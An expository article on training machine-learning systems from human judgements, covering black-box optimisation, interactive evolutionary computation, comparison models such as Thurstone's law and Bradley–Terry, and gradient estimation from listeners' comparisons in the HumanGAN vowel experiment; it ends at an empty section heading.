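# Training machine-learning systems on human judgements: black-box optimisation and crowdsourced human computation

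## How human judgements can direct the training of a model

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs do well on some measure of quality. For many tasks, a program can calculate this measure from a formula. It can count how many photographs a classifier has labelled correctly, for example, and repeat the count millions of times without human help. Other qualities have no formula. Whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or a face looks serious depends on how people perceive it, so finding out means asking them. Programs that train models on human judgements therefore show people a model's outputs, collect their answers and use those answers to change the model. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1980s for uses as different as computer graphics and hearing aids, and developers of language models now use related methods to fit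 their systems to people's preferences.

In *HumanGAN*, a small experiment in speech synthesis, Fujii, Saito and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce the Japanese vowel "a" in voices that listeners would accept as human. The network turned random numbers into two numbers describing the character of a voice, which other software used to synthesise one second of sound. Listeners recruited through Lancers, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the sounds.

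Each round began with 100 voices generated by the network. For each voice, the program drew a small random change, or perturbation, and made two versions, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. A listener heard both and compared them on a scale from 1 (the first is much more natural) to 5 (the second is much more natural), with 3 for no difference. After five perturbations per voice, the program used the answers to estimate how each voice should change to sound more natural. It then adjusted the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to move the voices that way, and the next round started from the adjusted network. The four rounds used 2,000 questions in total. When listeners scored the results, they found the later voices more natural than the earlier ones, even when the voices were made from random numbers that had not been used in training.

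In every method of this family, a model produces outputs, people answer queries about them, an algorithm uses the answers to change the model, and the cycle repeats. A query is one question to one person. That person is called a rater and may be a crowd worker, an expert or the eventual user. The objective is the quantity that training tries to raise, which here is the naturalness that listeners perceive.

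Neural networks normally learn by following the gradient of the objective, the direction in which a small change raises it fastest. If the objective has a known formula, the gradient can be calculated from it. Fujii and colleagues could compute how the voices depended on the weights, but they had no equation for how perceived naturalness depended on the voices, so they had to estimate that part of the gradient from the listeners' answers. This is a case of black-box optimisation, which means improving something whose quality one can test but whose formula and gradient are unknown.

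### People as steps in a program

Because listeners do the judging, the experiment is also a case of human computation, in which a program gives some of its steps to people and uses their answers as it would use the output of a function. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn brought the term into its current use with his 2005 doctoral thesis. His abstract for a talk on the subject, *Human Computation*, describes the approach as putting human brainpower to work on problems that "computers cannot yet solve". In a survey of the field, also titled *Human Computation*, Quinn and Bederson (2011) add the condition that the computer system must direct what the people do. Wikipedia does not meet this condition because its contributors decide for themselves which articles to write.

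Human computation gives people work that one would expect a computer to do. People often confuse it with crowdsourcing, a word Jeff Howe coined in the magazine *Wired* for taking a job from a designated worker, usually an employee, and offering it to a large, undefined group through an open call. The speech experiment used both, but either can occur alone. A designer who steers a program by picking favourites on a screen takes part in human computation with no crowd involved, and a company's open contest for a new logo is an example of crowdsourcing alone.

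Von Ahn's "yet" suits some tasks better than others. It suits image labelling, where people do the work of a program that somebody may write later. Von Ahn's abstract of *Human Computation* for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives collecting training data as one purpose of the work, so that computers can acquire the human skill. The word suits judgements of naturalness less well, because even if a future program might predict listeners' verdicts very well, those verdicts would still be the standard for judging the program.

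### Asking during training or beforehand

A developer could also collect every judgement first and train afterwards. Fujii and colleagues did something close to this in a separate step. They divided the two-dimensional space of voices into a grid and had 96 listeners score the naturalness of each cell from 1 to 5, with at least five scores per cell. They averaged the scores to make a complete map of perceived naturalness. They did not use the map in the training updates, but they did use it to choose the starting point, redrawing the network's random initial weights until its voices covered some of the more natural regions. The map later showed that training was moving the voices into better regions. It also showed why human judgements were needed, because listeners accepted voices well outside the range of the 199 real speakers in the researchers' recordings, and a model fitted to recordings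 alone would have missed those voices.

Such a map is practical with two dimensions, where ten steps along each make 100 cells. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) worked with seven adjustable properties of a spoken sentence, for which ten steps each would make ten million cells. A loop avoids querying most of those cells by concentrating on the regions that earlier answers favoured. Harrison and colleagues cite earlier work in which an adaptive procedure like this outperformed reverse correlation, a related technique whose questions do not depend on the answers.

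If a dataset is labelled once, many raters can work on it in parallel, training never has to pause for them, and other researchers can reuse the labels. But when training leads the model to produce outputs unlike any in the dataset, the old labels become a poor guide, and only new queries can show whether people like the new outputs.

### Using the judge or modelling the judge

No matter when people give their answers, a designer has to decide what should evaluate the outputs while the optimiser runs. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of systems in which a person selects among evolving candidate designs, Takagi (2001) distinguishes two approaches. In the analytical approach, engineers build a program that predicts how a person would evaluate an output, and use it in the optimisation system. In the synthetic approach, they don't model the person's judgement, but connect the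 person to the optimiser as a black box that receives outputs and returns evaluations.

Hearing aids illustrate the difference. The conventional way to fit one is to measure the patient's hearing, compare it with normal hearing and set the device to compensate for the loss. Takagi's Japanese version of the survey (2002) points out that such tests use pure tones or bands of noise, and capture only a small part of what happens between the ear and the experience of hearing. The synthetic alternative skips the measurement. The wearer listens to speech or music through the device and says how good it sounds, and an algorithm searches for settings that sound better to them.

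Takagi argued for this approach on the grounds that nobody could perfectly model something as individual as personal preference. His lecture slides, *Humanized Computational Intelligence with Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, state that "Human is superior to its model". This is hard to dispute as a claim about accuracy, at least when the objective is one person's own preference, because a model of the judge can be wrong in ways that the judge cannot. But people can supply only a limited number of judgements. Takagi's survey gives 10 or 20 rounds as the usual limit before fatigue stops a human evaluator, while a program can score outputs all day. Training that needs millions of evaluations therefore almost has to use the analytical approach. The reward model used for language models, a network that learns to predict human judgements and then scores outputs in people's place, is an analytical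 device in Takagi's sense. Some methods combine the two approaches by keeping a person in the loop and fitting a statistical model that takes little compute to the answers as they come in, using it only to decide what to ask next.

### What the answers change

Methods also differ in what they adjust. The speech experiment adjusted the generator's weights, about forty numbers in an unusually small network. Changing the weights changes everything the network produces afterwards, which is why the improvement carried over to random inputs not used in training.

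Other methods adjust only a few settings. Takagi's slides describe an experiment in which people listened to distorted speech while an evolutionary algorithm varied the eight coefficients of a filter meant to restore it. In the work of Harrison and colleagues, the settings were seven properties of a recorded sentence: its duration, the rate and depth of its variations in loudness, and four features of its pitch. The same team also used StyleGAN, a neural network that generates images, keeping its weights fixed and changing the latent vector, the list of numbers that the network turns into a picture. Such a search can find an image that people judge to be right, but it does not improve the generator.

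Reinforcement learning changes a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. In one of Takagi's examples, a LEGO robot built by H. H. Lund and colleagues, the policy was a controller that turned readings from two infrared sensors and four switches into movements. Children who could not have programmed the robot to avoid obstacles could still pick out the better movements, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the controller according to their choices.

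### Forms of query

The form of the question limits what an algorithm can do with the answer. In a rating, the rater scores a single output on an absolute scale, so a voice that averages 1.5 out of 5 is bad whatever the alternatives. In a comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs, which gives only their order. In a ranking, the rater orders several outputs at once. Ranking four outputs gives the order of all six pairs among them, and naming only the best and the worst gives the order of five. With a slider, the rater varies one property of the output continuously and stops where the result seems best. This gives the algorithm a recommended value, whereas the other forms give it judgements of values it had picked.

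The type of query limits how much information an answer can carry. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, a five-point rating 2.3 bits, an ordering of four outputs 4.6, and a slider with 100 positions 6.6. The low limit on two-way choices was one reason Harrison and colleagues used sliders. Real answers carry less information than these limits because raters waver between neighbouring positions. Richer queries also take longer to answer. But in an experiment where people chose colours to match words such as "lavender", Harrison and colleagues got better colours from sliders than from two-way choices, even after allowing for the extra time.

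Researchers often prefer comparisons to scores, even though comparisons look like the poorest form of query by this reckoning. Scoring requires a consistent scale, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3, the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon, and raters tend to stretch the scale to fit the range of outputs they have seen. Much of this inconsistency cancels out in a comparison. The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the example of someone judging two handwriting specimens in an unusually generous mood. Both look better than they otherwise would, but their order need not change. Comparing can also be less tiring. Takagi reports in a talk abstract that a version of evolutionary search based on paired comparisons caused users less fatigue and converged faster.

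Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that for one important class of problems, a search can progress at the same rate with comparisons as with scores. They considered smooth, bowl-shaped objectives with a single best point, and asked how quickly an algorithm's remaining error can shrink as the number of queries, T, grows. When the answers are scores with random noise, no algorithm can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. They then constructed an algorithm that receives only "better" or "worse" as answers, and showed that it achieves the same rate under the usual bell-curve noise. The rates match only in terms of T, because the guarantee for the comparison algorithm worsens faster than the theoretical limit as the number of adjustable values rises. Human preferences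 also may not have the smooth, single-bowl shape that the proof assumes.

Comparisons also don't measure how good a voice is, since the better of two may still be bad. Perhaps for this reason, Fujii and colleagues used comparisons to guide the training and ratings of single voices to evaluate the finished generator.

### From choices to a scale of quality

A record of which output won each comparison does not yet show how much better one output is than another. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, found a way to work this out from the inconsistency of the answers. The same observer, given the same pair on two occasions, sometimes chooses differently. Thurstone's explanation was that the perceived quality of a thing fluctuates around a typical value, following a bell curve, and that the observer picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If A's typical value is far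 above B's, the fluctuations hardly ever reverse the order and almost every answer favours A. If the two values are close, reversals are common and the answers split nearly evenly. The share of answers favouring A therefore measures the distance between them. In full, the law reads

SA − SB = x · √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

where SA and SB are the typical values, σA and σB are the sizes of the fluctuations, and x is the observed share for A converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. The correlation r records how far the two fluctuations rise and fall together, and this is where the generous mood comes in: a positive r makes the difference between the items steadier than it would be if the two fluctuated independently. Thurstone simplified the equation in stages. The simplest version, Case V, sets r to zero, treats all fluctuations as equal in size and uses that size as the unit, which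 leaves SA − SB = 1.414x. If 76% of answers favour A, then x is 0.71 and A lies one unit above B. Thurstone thought this version fit only for "rather coarse scaling".

The calculation uses no physical measurement. Looking back on the work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit "frankly subjective" but said that its internal consistency could be checked. Suppose that 76% of answers prefer A to B and 76% prefer B to C. Each gap is one unit, so the two together predict that 92% will prefer A to C. A result of 60% would show that a single scale cannot describe these judgements. Thurstone also stated that pooling many people's answers requires assuming that the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features. If half the listeners love breathy voices and the other half hate them, an even vote between a breathy voice and a clear one does not mean that anybody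 finds them equal.

Language-model developers commonly use a close relative of this law, the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an output three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. The logarithm of the strength is the item's utility, the hidden number that the model assigns to an output to explain people's choices. Written with utilities uA and uB, the formula becomes

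P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Harrison and colleagues show how this can arise from a rater with a noisy sense of quality. Each time, the rater perceives each output's utility plus some random noise and chooses the output with the higher total. Bell-curve noise gives Thurstone's law, and noise from the slightly different extreme-value distribution gives the formula above. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well in practice. The derivation also shows that utility is measured relative to the noise, so the same two voices lie further apart on a scale built from careful listeners' judgements than on one built from distracted listeners' judgements.

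Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent a stable circle of preferences, in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. It also has no zero point, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore never show whether an output is acceptable. Estimating the gap between two outputs also requires some disagreement. If A beats B in every comparison and there are no other data, the order is certain but the estimated gap is infinite.

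### Why small improvements are hard to confirm

When two outputs differ in utility by 3, 95% of judgements favour the better one. A gap of 1 reduces this share to 73%, and a gap of 0.1 reduces it to 52.5%. For small gaps, the share exceeds one half by about a quarter of the gap. Out of 1,000 answers on a pair 0.1 apart, about 525 should favour the better output, but two equally good outputs would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Collecting more answers helps, but the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting an improvement one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many.

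Jamieson and colleagues' analysis shows how much a search is affected when raters become less reliable as the options get closer. If a hypothetical rater's chance of being right stays the same however close the two options are, their formulas show that an algorithm's error can fall exponentially with the number of queries, T. If reliability declines as the options approach each other, as in both Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model, the error falls at the much slower rate of 1/√T. The decline slows progress late in training, when the remaining improvements are small and the raters' answers are nearly random.

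Fujii and colleagues faced a version of the problem when choosing the size of their perturbations. When the changes were very small, listeners could not hear the difference between the two voices, so their answers gave no direction for updating the network. Very large changes were easy to hear but made the estimated direction inaccurate. The team chose a size after trying several in preliminary experiments.

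Takagi held that two outputs a user cannot distinguish are equally good for that user's purposes, so the search has a broad target area and can stop anywhere within it. That seems right for someone choosing a hearing-aid setting or a picture. It is less reassuring for training that proceeds in many small steps, because small differences in utility add up. If each of ten steps improves utility by 0.1, only 52.5% of raters' answers would favour each new output over the one before, but the total gap would be 1, and 73% of answers would favour the last output over the first.

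## Evolutionary search in which people choose the survivors

Raters struggle to confirm a small improvement but can quickly pick a few favourites from a varied set, and evolutionary search relies on this easier judgement. Its best-known form, the genetic algorithm, imitates the breeding of plants and animals. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and describes each with a genome, a list of values such as the eight coefficients of a speech filter. A fitness function scores every candidate, and selection picks parents, favouring those with high scores. Crossover then combines two parents, for example by taking some coefficients from one filter and the rest from the other, and mutation changes a few values at random. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

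A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, or a list of the candidates that should breed, and a person can provide either. Replacing the fitness function with a person gives interactive evolutionary computation, the subject of Takagi's survey. The user sees or hears what each genome produces, such as a filtered sentence, and never has to deal with the filter's coefficients. Unlike natural evolution strategies, which use a population's scores to estimate a gradient, a genetic algorithm passes on the survivors' genes.

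### From biomorphs to hearing aids

Takagi traces the field to the biomorphs that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. Dawkins's program drew branching figures from a few genes, which set the number and angles of the branches. The user picked a figure, the program drew mutated versions of it, and the user picked again. Even without crossover, simple figures could turn into shapes resembling insects, which showed how easily repeated selection among random changes produces varied forms.

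The artist Karl Sims evolved mathematical formulas instead. Takagi explains the technique with SBART, a similar program. For each pixel, a formula uses the horizontal and vertical position to calculate three numbers, which set the pixel's hue, brightness and saturation. The formulas combine arithmetic with functions such as sine and logarithm, so changing one term can transform the whole picture. SBART shows 20 pictures at a time, and the user picks the parents of the next 20. Users only have to choose the pictures they like, which anyone can do, so they don't need the rare ability to write a formula for a picture they have in mind.

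Takagi's survey covers about 250 papers, most from after 1995. Art and animation form the largest group, but by then engineers were using the method too. In the speech-filter experiment, listeners who had not guided the search also found that the evolved filter improved the distorted speech. In tests with speech, noisy speech and music, hearing-aid users preferred evolved settings to those from a conventional method of compensating for hearing loss. Herdy had three professional tasters at a Berlin coffee company search for a blend of five coffees that would match a target. By the eleventh generation, they could not tell the blend from the target.

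### Why fatigue keeps the search small

A genetic algorithm with a computable fitness function can evaluate hundreds of candidates in every generation, but a person can't. If the candidates are images, the size of the screen limits how many the user can compare. Sounds and videos play one after another, so the user can compare only as many as they can remember. Fatigue also stops most users after 10 or 20 generations, so a search with 20 candidates per generation depends on only 200 to 400 judgements.

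The same user's judgements also fluctuate. Takagi thought evolutionary search could tolerate this, and cited simulations in which fluctuations as large as those measured in real users had hardly any effect on convergence. Takagi's main reason was the broad target area described earlier. Selection from a population also helps, because if a user overlooks a good candidate, others with some of the same genes may survive.

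This protection is weaker when the population is kept small to avoid tiring the user. A few poor choices in a row can then remove a useful trait, and only a lucky mutation can bring it back. The protection also applies only to random error. If a user consistently favours an unhelpful trait, selection will spread it through the population.

### Asking less of each user

One remedy is to make each answer easier to give. On a 100-point scale, a user may hesitate between 62 and 63, although the difference hardly matters. Researchers tried scales with five or seven steps, which users found significantly easier. Rounding the scores discards information, but in simulations this slowed the search only after several dozen generations, by which time a human user would have stopped. Asking users only to pick the parents is even less tiring, but makes the search less precise because all the rejected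 candidates count as equally bad.

Another remedy is to predict some of the ratings. One system that Takagi describes bred 200 candidates internally and showed the user only the ten with the highest predicted scores. It used a simple surrogate model, which based each prediction on how close the new genome was to genomes the user had already rated. But the distance between genomes is a poor measure of how similar candidates seem to people. In a drawing of a face, changes to the eyebrows and mouth affect the expression more than equal changes to the nose. Users also judge candidates relative to others in the same generation, so early ratings are a poor basis for later predictions. In one set of experiments, arranging candidates by predicted score helped in simulations, but not enough to reduce real users' fatigue.

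Giving users more control can also shorten the search. In a system for composing faces from memory, users could lock a feature they were satisfied with, such as the eyes, so that crossover and mutation did not change it. Each step took about 30% longer, but the search needed fewer steps and finished sooner, and the faces came closer to the target.

Some systems infer preferences from people's behaviour instead of asking for ratings. Takagi describes a plan to evolve banner advertisements by counting clicks, and in the video game Galactic Arms Race, new weapons evolve based on how people play. According to slides from the University of Texas at Austin, over 1,000 players evolved 379,081 weapons in two months. However, behaviour is ambiguous evidence of preference, since people may click on an advertisement because it is strange.

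### Sharing the work among many people

A search can also outlast any one user if others continue it. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where people evolved pictures and published the ones they liked. Another visitor could then evolve new pictures from a published one, which the team called branching. A small neural network drew each picture, and the evolutionary algorithm could add parts to it, so pictures late in a long line of descent could be more complex than their ancestors.

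When Secretan and colleagues wrote, users had published over 7,000 pictures after more than 140,000 generations. The average of about 20 generations per published picture was close to the usual limit for a single user, but branching let users build on each other's generations. The work was still unevenly shared, since the site had received almost 90,000 visits but most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users.

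Branching also avoids combining conflicting tastes. Secretan and colleagues argue that systems in which everyone votes on one population can produce mediocre results that satisfy nobody. On Picbreeder, two people who disagree about a picture can each take it in a different direction. Many users started with no particular target, and the results led Woolley and Stanley to ask, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether setting a goal in advance can itself harm a search.

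The music experiment DarwinTunes pooled its listeners' judgements. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) bred short loops of sound for 2,513 generations using ratings from 6,931 people. Visitors to a website rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", and the program bred from the most popular ones (The World, *Musical Evolution Shaped by Consumers*, 2013). The loops soon became more musical, with more pleasing chords and rhythms.

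Then progress slowed, although the experiment ran for more than a hundred times as many generations as one user could have managed. A summary of the work by the BEACON Center, an American institute for the study of evolution, suggests that crossover was probably breaking up the combinations of complex rhythm and clear chords that appealing loops tended to have. More raters could not fix this poor method of producing offspring, although sharing the work had removed the limit of fatigue.

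### Who proposes and who judges

*From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a review of cultural evolution, cites a comment on DarwinTunes objecting that real music evolves through musicians' guided changes rather than random ones. An interactive genetic algorithm leaves crossover and mutation to the computer, but in a human-based genetic algorithm, people make the changes as well as judging them.

Alex Kosorukoff developed the human-based version from Free Knowledge Exchange, a Russian online forum that opened in 1998. Its participants posted questions and proposed answers in ordinary language. As Takagi describes it, they could also combine existing answers (the equivalent of crossover) or revise one (the equivalent of mutation). An answer's fitness was the number of participants who endorsed it. People are well suited to this work because random changes to a sentence usually produce nonsense, whereas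 a person can change its meaning and keep it grammatical. The disadvantage is that contributors have to write as well as choose.

Other genetic algorithms optimise for human perception without collecting human judgements. In *Optimisation of Nonlinear Motion Cueing Algorithm Based on Genetic Algorithm*, Asadi, Mohamed and colleagues (2015) used one to tune the washout filter of a driving simulator. The filter converts a car's motion into movements that a platform can make in a small space, and gently returns the platform to the centre. Their fitness function used a mathematical model of the vestibular system, the organs of balance in the inner ear, to calculate how far the driver's sensations in the simulator would differ from those in a real car. The algorithm searched for settings that kept this difference small and the platform within its limits.

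No live rater took part in this search, so it belongs to Takagi's analytical approach. Takagi's survey also describes a live-rater approach to a similar problem. A person arm-wrestles a robot, and the algorithm adjusts the robot's control rules according to whether the match feels like one against a human, which a model of the inner ear could hardly judge.

### Searching inside a trained generator

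SBART and Picbreeder can produce an enormous range of pictures, most of which look like nothing in particular. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) restricted the search to one kind of object by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learns from the second's output to produce more convincing images. The team trained separate generators for shoes, faces and chairs.

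Each generator turned 20 latent variables into a picture, and these variables served as the genome. The program began with 20 random genomes and displayed their pictures. The user clicked on any that had desirable traits and set the strength of mutation with a slider. If the user picked three, the program carried those three forward, added two new random genomes to supply fresh features, and filled the other 15 places by crossover. It copied each of an offspring's 20 numbers from one of two parents, chosen at random. Mutation then had a 50% chance of adding random noise to a genome. At the lowest slider setting the noise was zero, and at the highest it was as large as the normal variation in the latent variables.

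Sixteen volunteers practised on chairs, then tried to recreate a shoe and a face, using at least ten generations for each. They rated their own success from 1 to 5, averaging 3.8 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Many had a close match for the shoe within a few generations, but they could usually reproduce only a few characteristics of the face. To check for progress, Bontrager and colleagues shuffled all the pictures each person had selected and asked that person to pick the best. On average, the chosen shoe came 56% of the way through the search and the chosen face 79%, which suggests that the faces were still improving near the end.

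The comparison put faces at a disadvantage in two ways. People notice small differences between faces that they would ignore between shoes. The shoe targets also came from the generator, so some set of latent variables was certain to reproduce each one. For the face, volunteers could choose a public-domain photograph or one of themselves, and the generator may not have been able to produce that face. The scores therefore don't show how much of the difficulty lay in the search and how much in the generator.

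A trained generator makes the search easier because almost every genome produces a recognisable shoe or face, so the user wastes few judgements on meaningless pictures. Similar latent variables usually give similar images, so a mild mutation changes the picture only slightly. Features can also survive crossover, and over half of the volunteers relied on this, selecting one picture for its hair and another for the shape of its face and waiting for the two to merge. But crossover did not always combine features cleanly. The program also sometimes lost the best picture, and many volunteers asked for a way to save it. Repeated breeding could also produce combinations of latent variables unlike those used in training, which probably explains why visual defects accumulated.

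Hall and Yaman (2024) added pooled ratings to this kind of search in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*. Five people rated 15 abstract images from 1 to 10 in each of 25 generations, and their average rating served as each image's fitness. A second search began from the same images but replaced the raters with a neural network trained to predict aesthetic ratings. Thirty-one other people then compared the best images from each search with random ones. They preferred the human-guided images 60% of the time and the automatically guided ones 49% of the time.

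Human judgement therefore worked better than that automatic score, but the improvement was modest given that it took 1,875 individual ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap in utility of only 0.4. The program occasionally replaced near-duplicates with new images from random genomes, and the raters scored 14 of these 17 new images above the average of their generation. Hall and Yaman suggest that people liked the novelty. The evolved images may also not have been much better than what the generator could produce at random.

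### Breeding images with diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They need a different form of crossover. *Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) uses a model that takes 1,000 steps and adds a little new noise along the way. The finished image depends on all of this noise, so the genome is the starting noise plus the whole sequence of additions. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the genome contains more than 65 million numbers, compared with 20 in Deep Interactive Evolution.

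To breed two images, the program blends their noise at each of the earlier steps and draws new noise at the later ones, which acts as mutation. Blending more steps makes the offspring more alike, so the program blends more of them as the search proceeds. Kumada and colleagues blended the noise by spherical interpolation, which moves from one pattern to the other without losing strength. Averaging two independent patterns would make the noise about 30% weaker, and the network is designed for noise of a fixed strength.

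In a trial, the researchers acted as the users, picking two parents from ten images in each generation. This produced mostly thick, bold versions of the digit 5 by the sixth generation and L-shaped sofas by the seventh. The sofas reliably inherited their overall shape, but details such as the cushions kept changing because the early steps mainly settle the large structure. Each generation also took 40 to 50 seconds to produce, which adds to the user's burden. The trial shows that the crossover can work when a person chooses the parents, but because it had no outside users, it did not measure how tiring or effective the search would be for other people.

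### Learning which differences matter

Most of the searches above narrow the population towards a favourite, but a user may prefer to see a range of good possibilities. Quality-diversity algorithms look for such a range. A common one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible outputs into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best output for each cell. The cells for a robot arm can be the positions that its tip reaches, but it is much less clear which features should define the cells for pictures of a bear.

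Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn these features from judgements of similarity. A rater sees three outputs and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A model places each output at a point in a space with only a few dimensions, and training adjusts the model so that distances between the points agree with the answers. If the rater finds output 1 more like output 2 than output 3, training lowers the quantity

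max(0, m + D(z1, z2) − D(z1, z3))

where z1, z2 and z3 are the points for the three outputs, D is the distance between two points, and m is a margin. The quantity reaches zero once output 3 lies further from output 1 than output 2 does, by at least m. The dimensions of this space then define the cells. As the search finds better outputs, the method collects new judgements about them and updates the space. A separate score still decides which output is best in each cell, so the raters' answers determine what counts as different but not what counts as good.

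Ding and colleagues first tested the method with simulated answers, to compare the learned features with the true ones. For the robot arm, the answers came from the actual positions of the tip. The performance score adds up the quality of the best output in each cell. When everything found during the search was counted, the method scored 72.5, close to the 74.8 of a search that used the true positions directly. A version that collected all its judgements before the search scored only 54.5, because it had learned from random, mostly poor outputs. In a maze task, the advantage of updating during the search disappeared when they counted only the outputs each method kept at the end.

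They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. A network called DreamSim, trained on people's similarity judgements, replaced live raters. People compared the resulting sets of images with sets that Stable Diffusion had generated at random and an automatic score had filtered. They preferred the method's more diverse sets in 58% of cases and the filtered random sets in 32%, and were undecided in the rest.

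*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023) describes a system in which the user steers the search directly. The system shows four architectural floor plans and asks the user to pick a favourite. It then breeds and tests many more plans around that choice, using a formula for quality and fixed measures of difference, before offering four more from the same region. Each answer to an easy question therefore guides a large amount of automatic search. In tests with simulated users, the system produced plans closer to the users' tastes than ordinary MAP-Elites did, although it explored less widely. Because simulated users do not get tired, the experiment could not measure whether real users would find the system less tiring.

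## Estimating a gradient from human comparisons

A genetic algorithm learns mostly from the candidates it keeps, while gradient methods also learn from the ones listeners reject. When a listener compares two versions of a voice that have been changed in opposite directions, their preference is evidence for one direction and against the other. Gradient methods combine many small comparisons to estimate the direction in which quality rises fastest, then move the output or the model a short way in that direction. Mathematicians call these zeroth-order methods because they estimate the gradient from trial results alone.

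### How answers become a direction

The vowel experiment in HumanGAN, by Fujii and colleagues, is a simple example of the calculation. Here x is the pair of numbers that describes a voice, and D(x) is the voice's perceived naturalness, from 0 (very unnatural) to 1 (very natural). The program draws each component of a perturbation Δ from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a listener compares x + Δ with x − Δ. The program scores the listener's answer as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, with positive scores for answers that favour x + Δ, and treats the score as the difference in naturalness, D(x + Δ) − D(x − Δ).

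If the perturbation is small, naturalness changes almost in a straight line between the two versions, so

D(x + Δ) − D(x − Δ) ≈ 2 Δ · ∇D(x)

where ∇D(x) is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. A single answer therefore measures only how far uphill Δ points. To get a direction, the program multiplies each answer by its perturbation. A perturbation that improved the voice then counts forwards, one that made it worse counts backwards, and one that made no audible difference drops out. Over many random perturbations, the sideways parts cancel and the uphill parts add up. The average approaches 2σ² times the gradient, so the program can estimate the gradient as

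∇D(x) ≈ (a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + a_RΔ_R) / (2σ²R)

where a₁ to a_R are the answers to R perturbations. Fujii and colleagues write σ instead of σ² in the denominator. They set σ to 1, so this made no difference, and with any other value it would only change the length of the step.

Suppose σ is 1 and a listener judges two perturbations of a voice. For the first, (0.8, −0.3), the listener slightly prefers the version with the perturbation added, so the answer is +0.5 and the contribution is (0.4, −0.15). For the second, (−0.2, 1.1), the listener slightly prefers the version with the perturbation subtracted, so the answer is −0.5 and the contribution is (0.1, −0.55). The contributions add up to (0.5, −0.7), and dividing by 2 × 2 gives (0.125, −0.175). According to this rough estimate, the voice would sound more natural if its first number rose and its second fell.

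The voice is the output of a network, so the program changes it by adjusting the network's weights. It uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for working backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight affects the output. If increasing a weight raises the voice's first number at a rate of 2 and its second at a rate of 1, this voice contributes 2 × 0.125 + 1 × (−0.175) = 0.075 to the weight's gradient, so the program should raise the weight slightly. The program adds up these contributions over all 100 voices, multiplies the total by a small learning rate (0.0015 in the experiment) and adds the result to the weight.

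This division of labour saves many queries. The program estimates the gradient for two numbers from the listeners' answers, then works out exactly what that gradient implies for about forty weights. If it perturbed the weights instead, it would have to estimate a gradient component for each weight from the answers, and the listeners would have to compare whole generators.

### Why the program perturbs in both directions

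The estimate comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, derived from first principles. They start from a cloud of candidates instead of a single one, and work out how the cloud's average score would change if the cloud moved. For a bell-shaped cloud with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the average score is the average of

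f(z) × (z − μ) / σ²

over candidates z drawn from the cloud, where f(z) is a candidate's score. The formula requires only scores, so it works even if f is a person.

The method also works with perturbations in one direction only, but much less well. If every voice near x has a naturalness of about 0.7, the program multiplies every perturbation by roughly 0.7, whether it helped or not, and needs many random perturbations to cancel one another out. Taking the difference in naturalness between two opposite versions removes the 0.7. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the same pairing, called mirrored sampling, as a way to reduce the variance of gradient estimates when a computer does the scoring.

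Pairing also removes much of the error from treating a curved objective as linear. Curvature changes the naturalness of x + Δ and x − Δ by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025), which applies the technique to policies, gives the remaining error as proportional to σ². Another advantage is that human raters can compare the two points instead of scoring each one.

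Natural evolution strategies can also adjust the size of the cloud, σ, during the search. Wierstra and colleagues found that the plain gradient works badly for this. Typical updates grow in proportion to 1/σ as the cloud shrinks, so the search overshoots when steps should be precise, and updates become tiny when the cloud is very large. They corrected this with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the cloud as a whole. HumanGAN uses the method only to move the centre, with a fixed σ that the researchers have to choose.

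### What the vowel experiment measured

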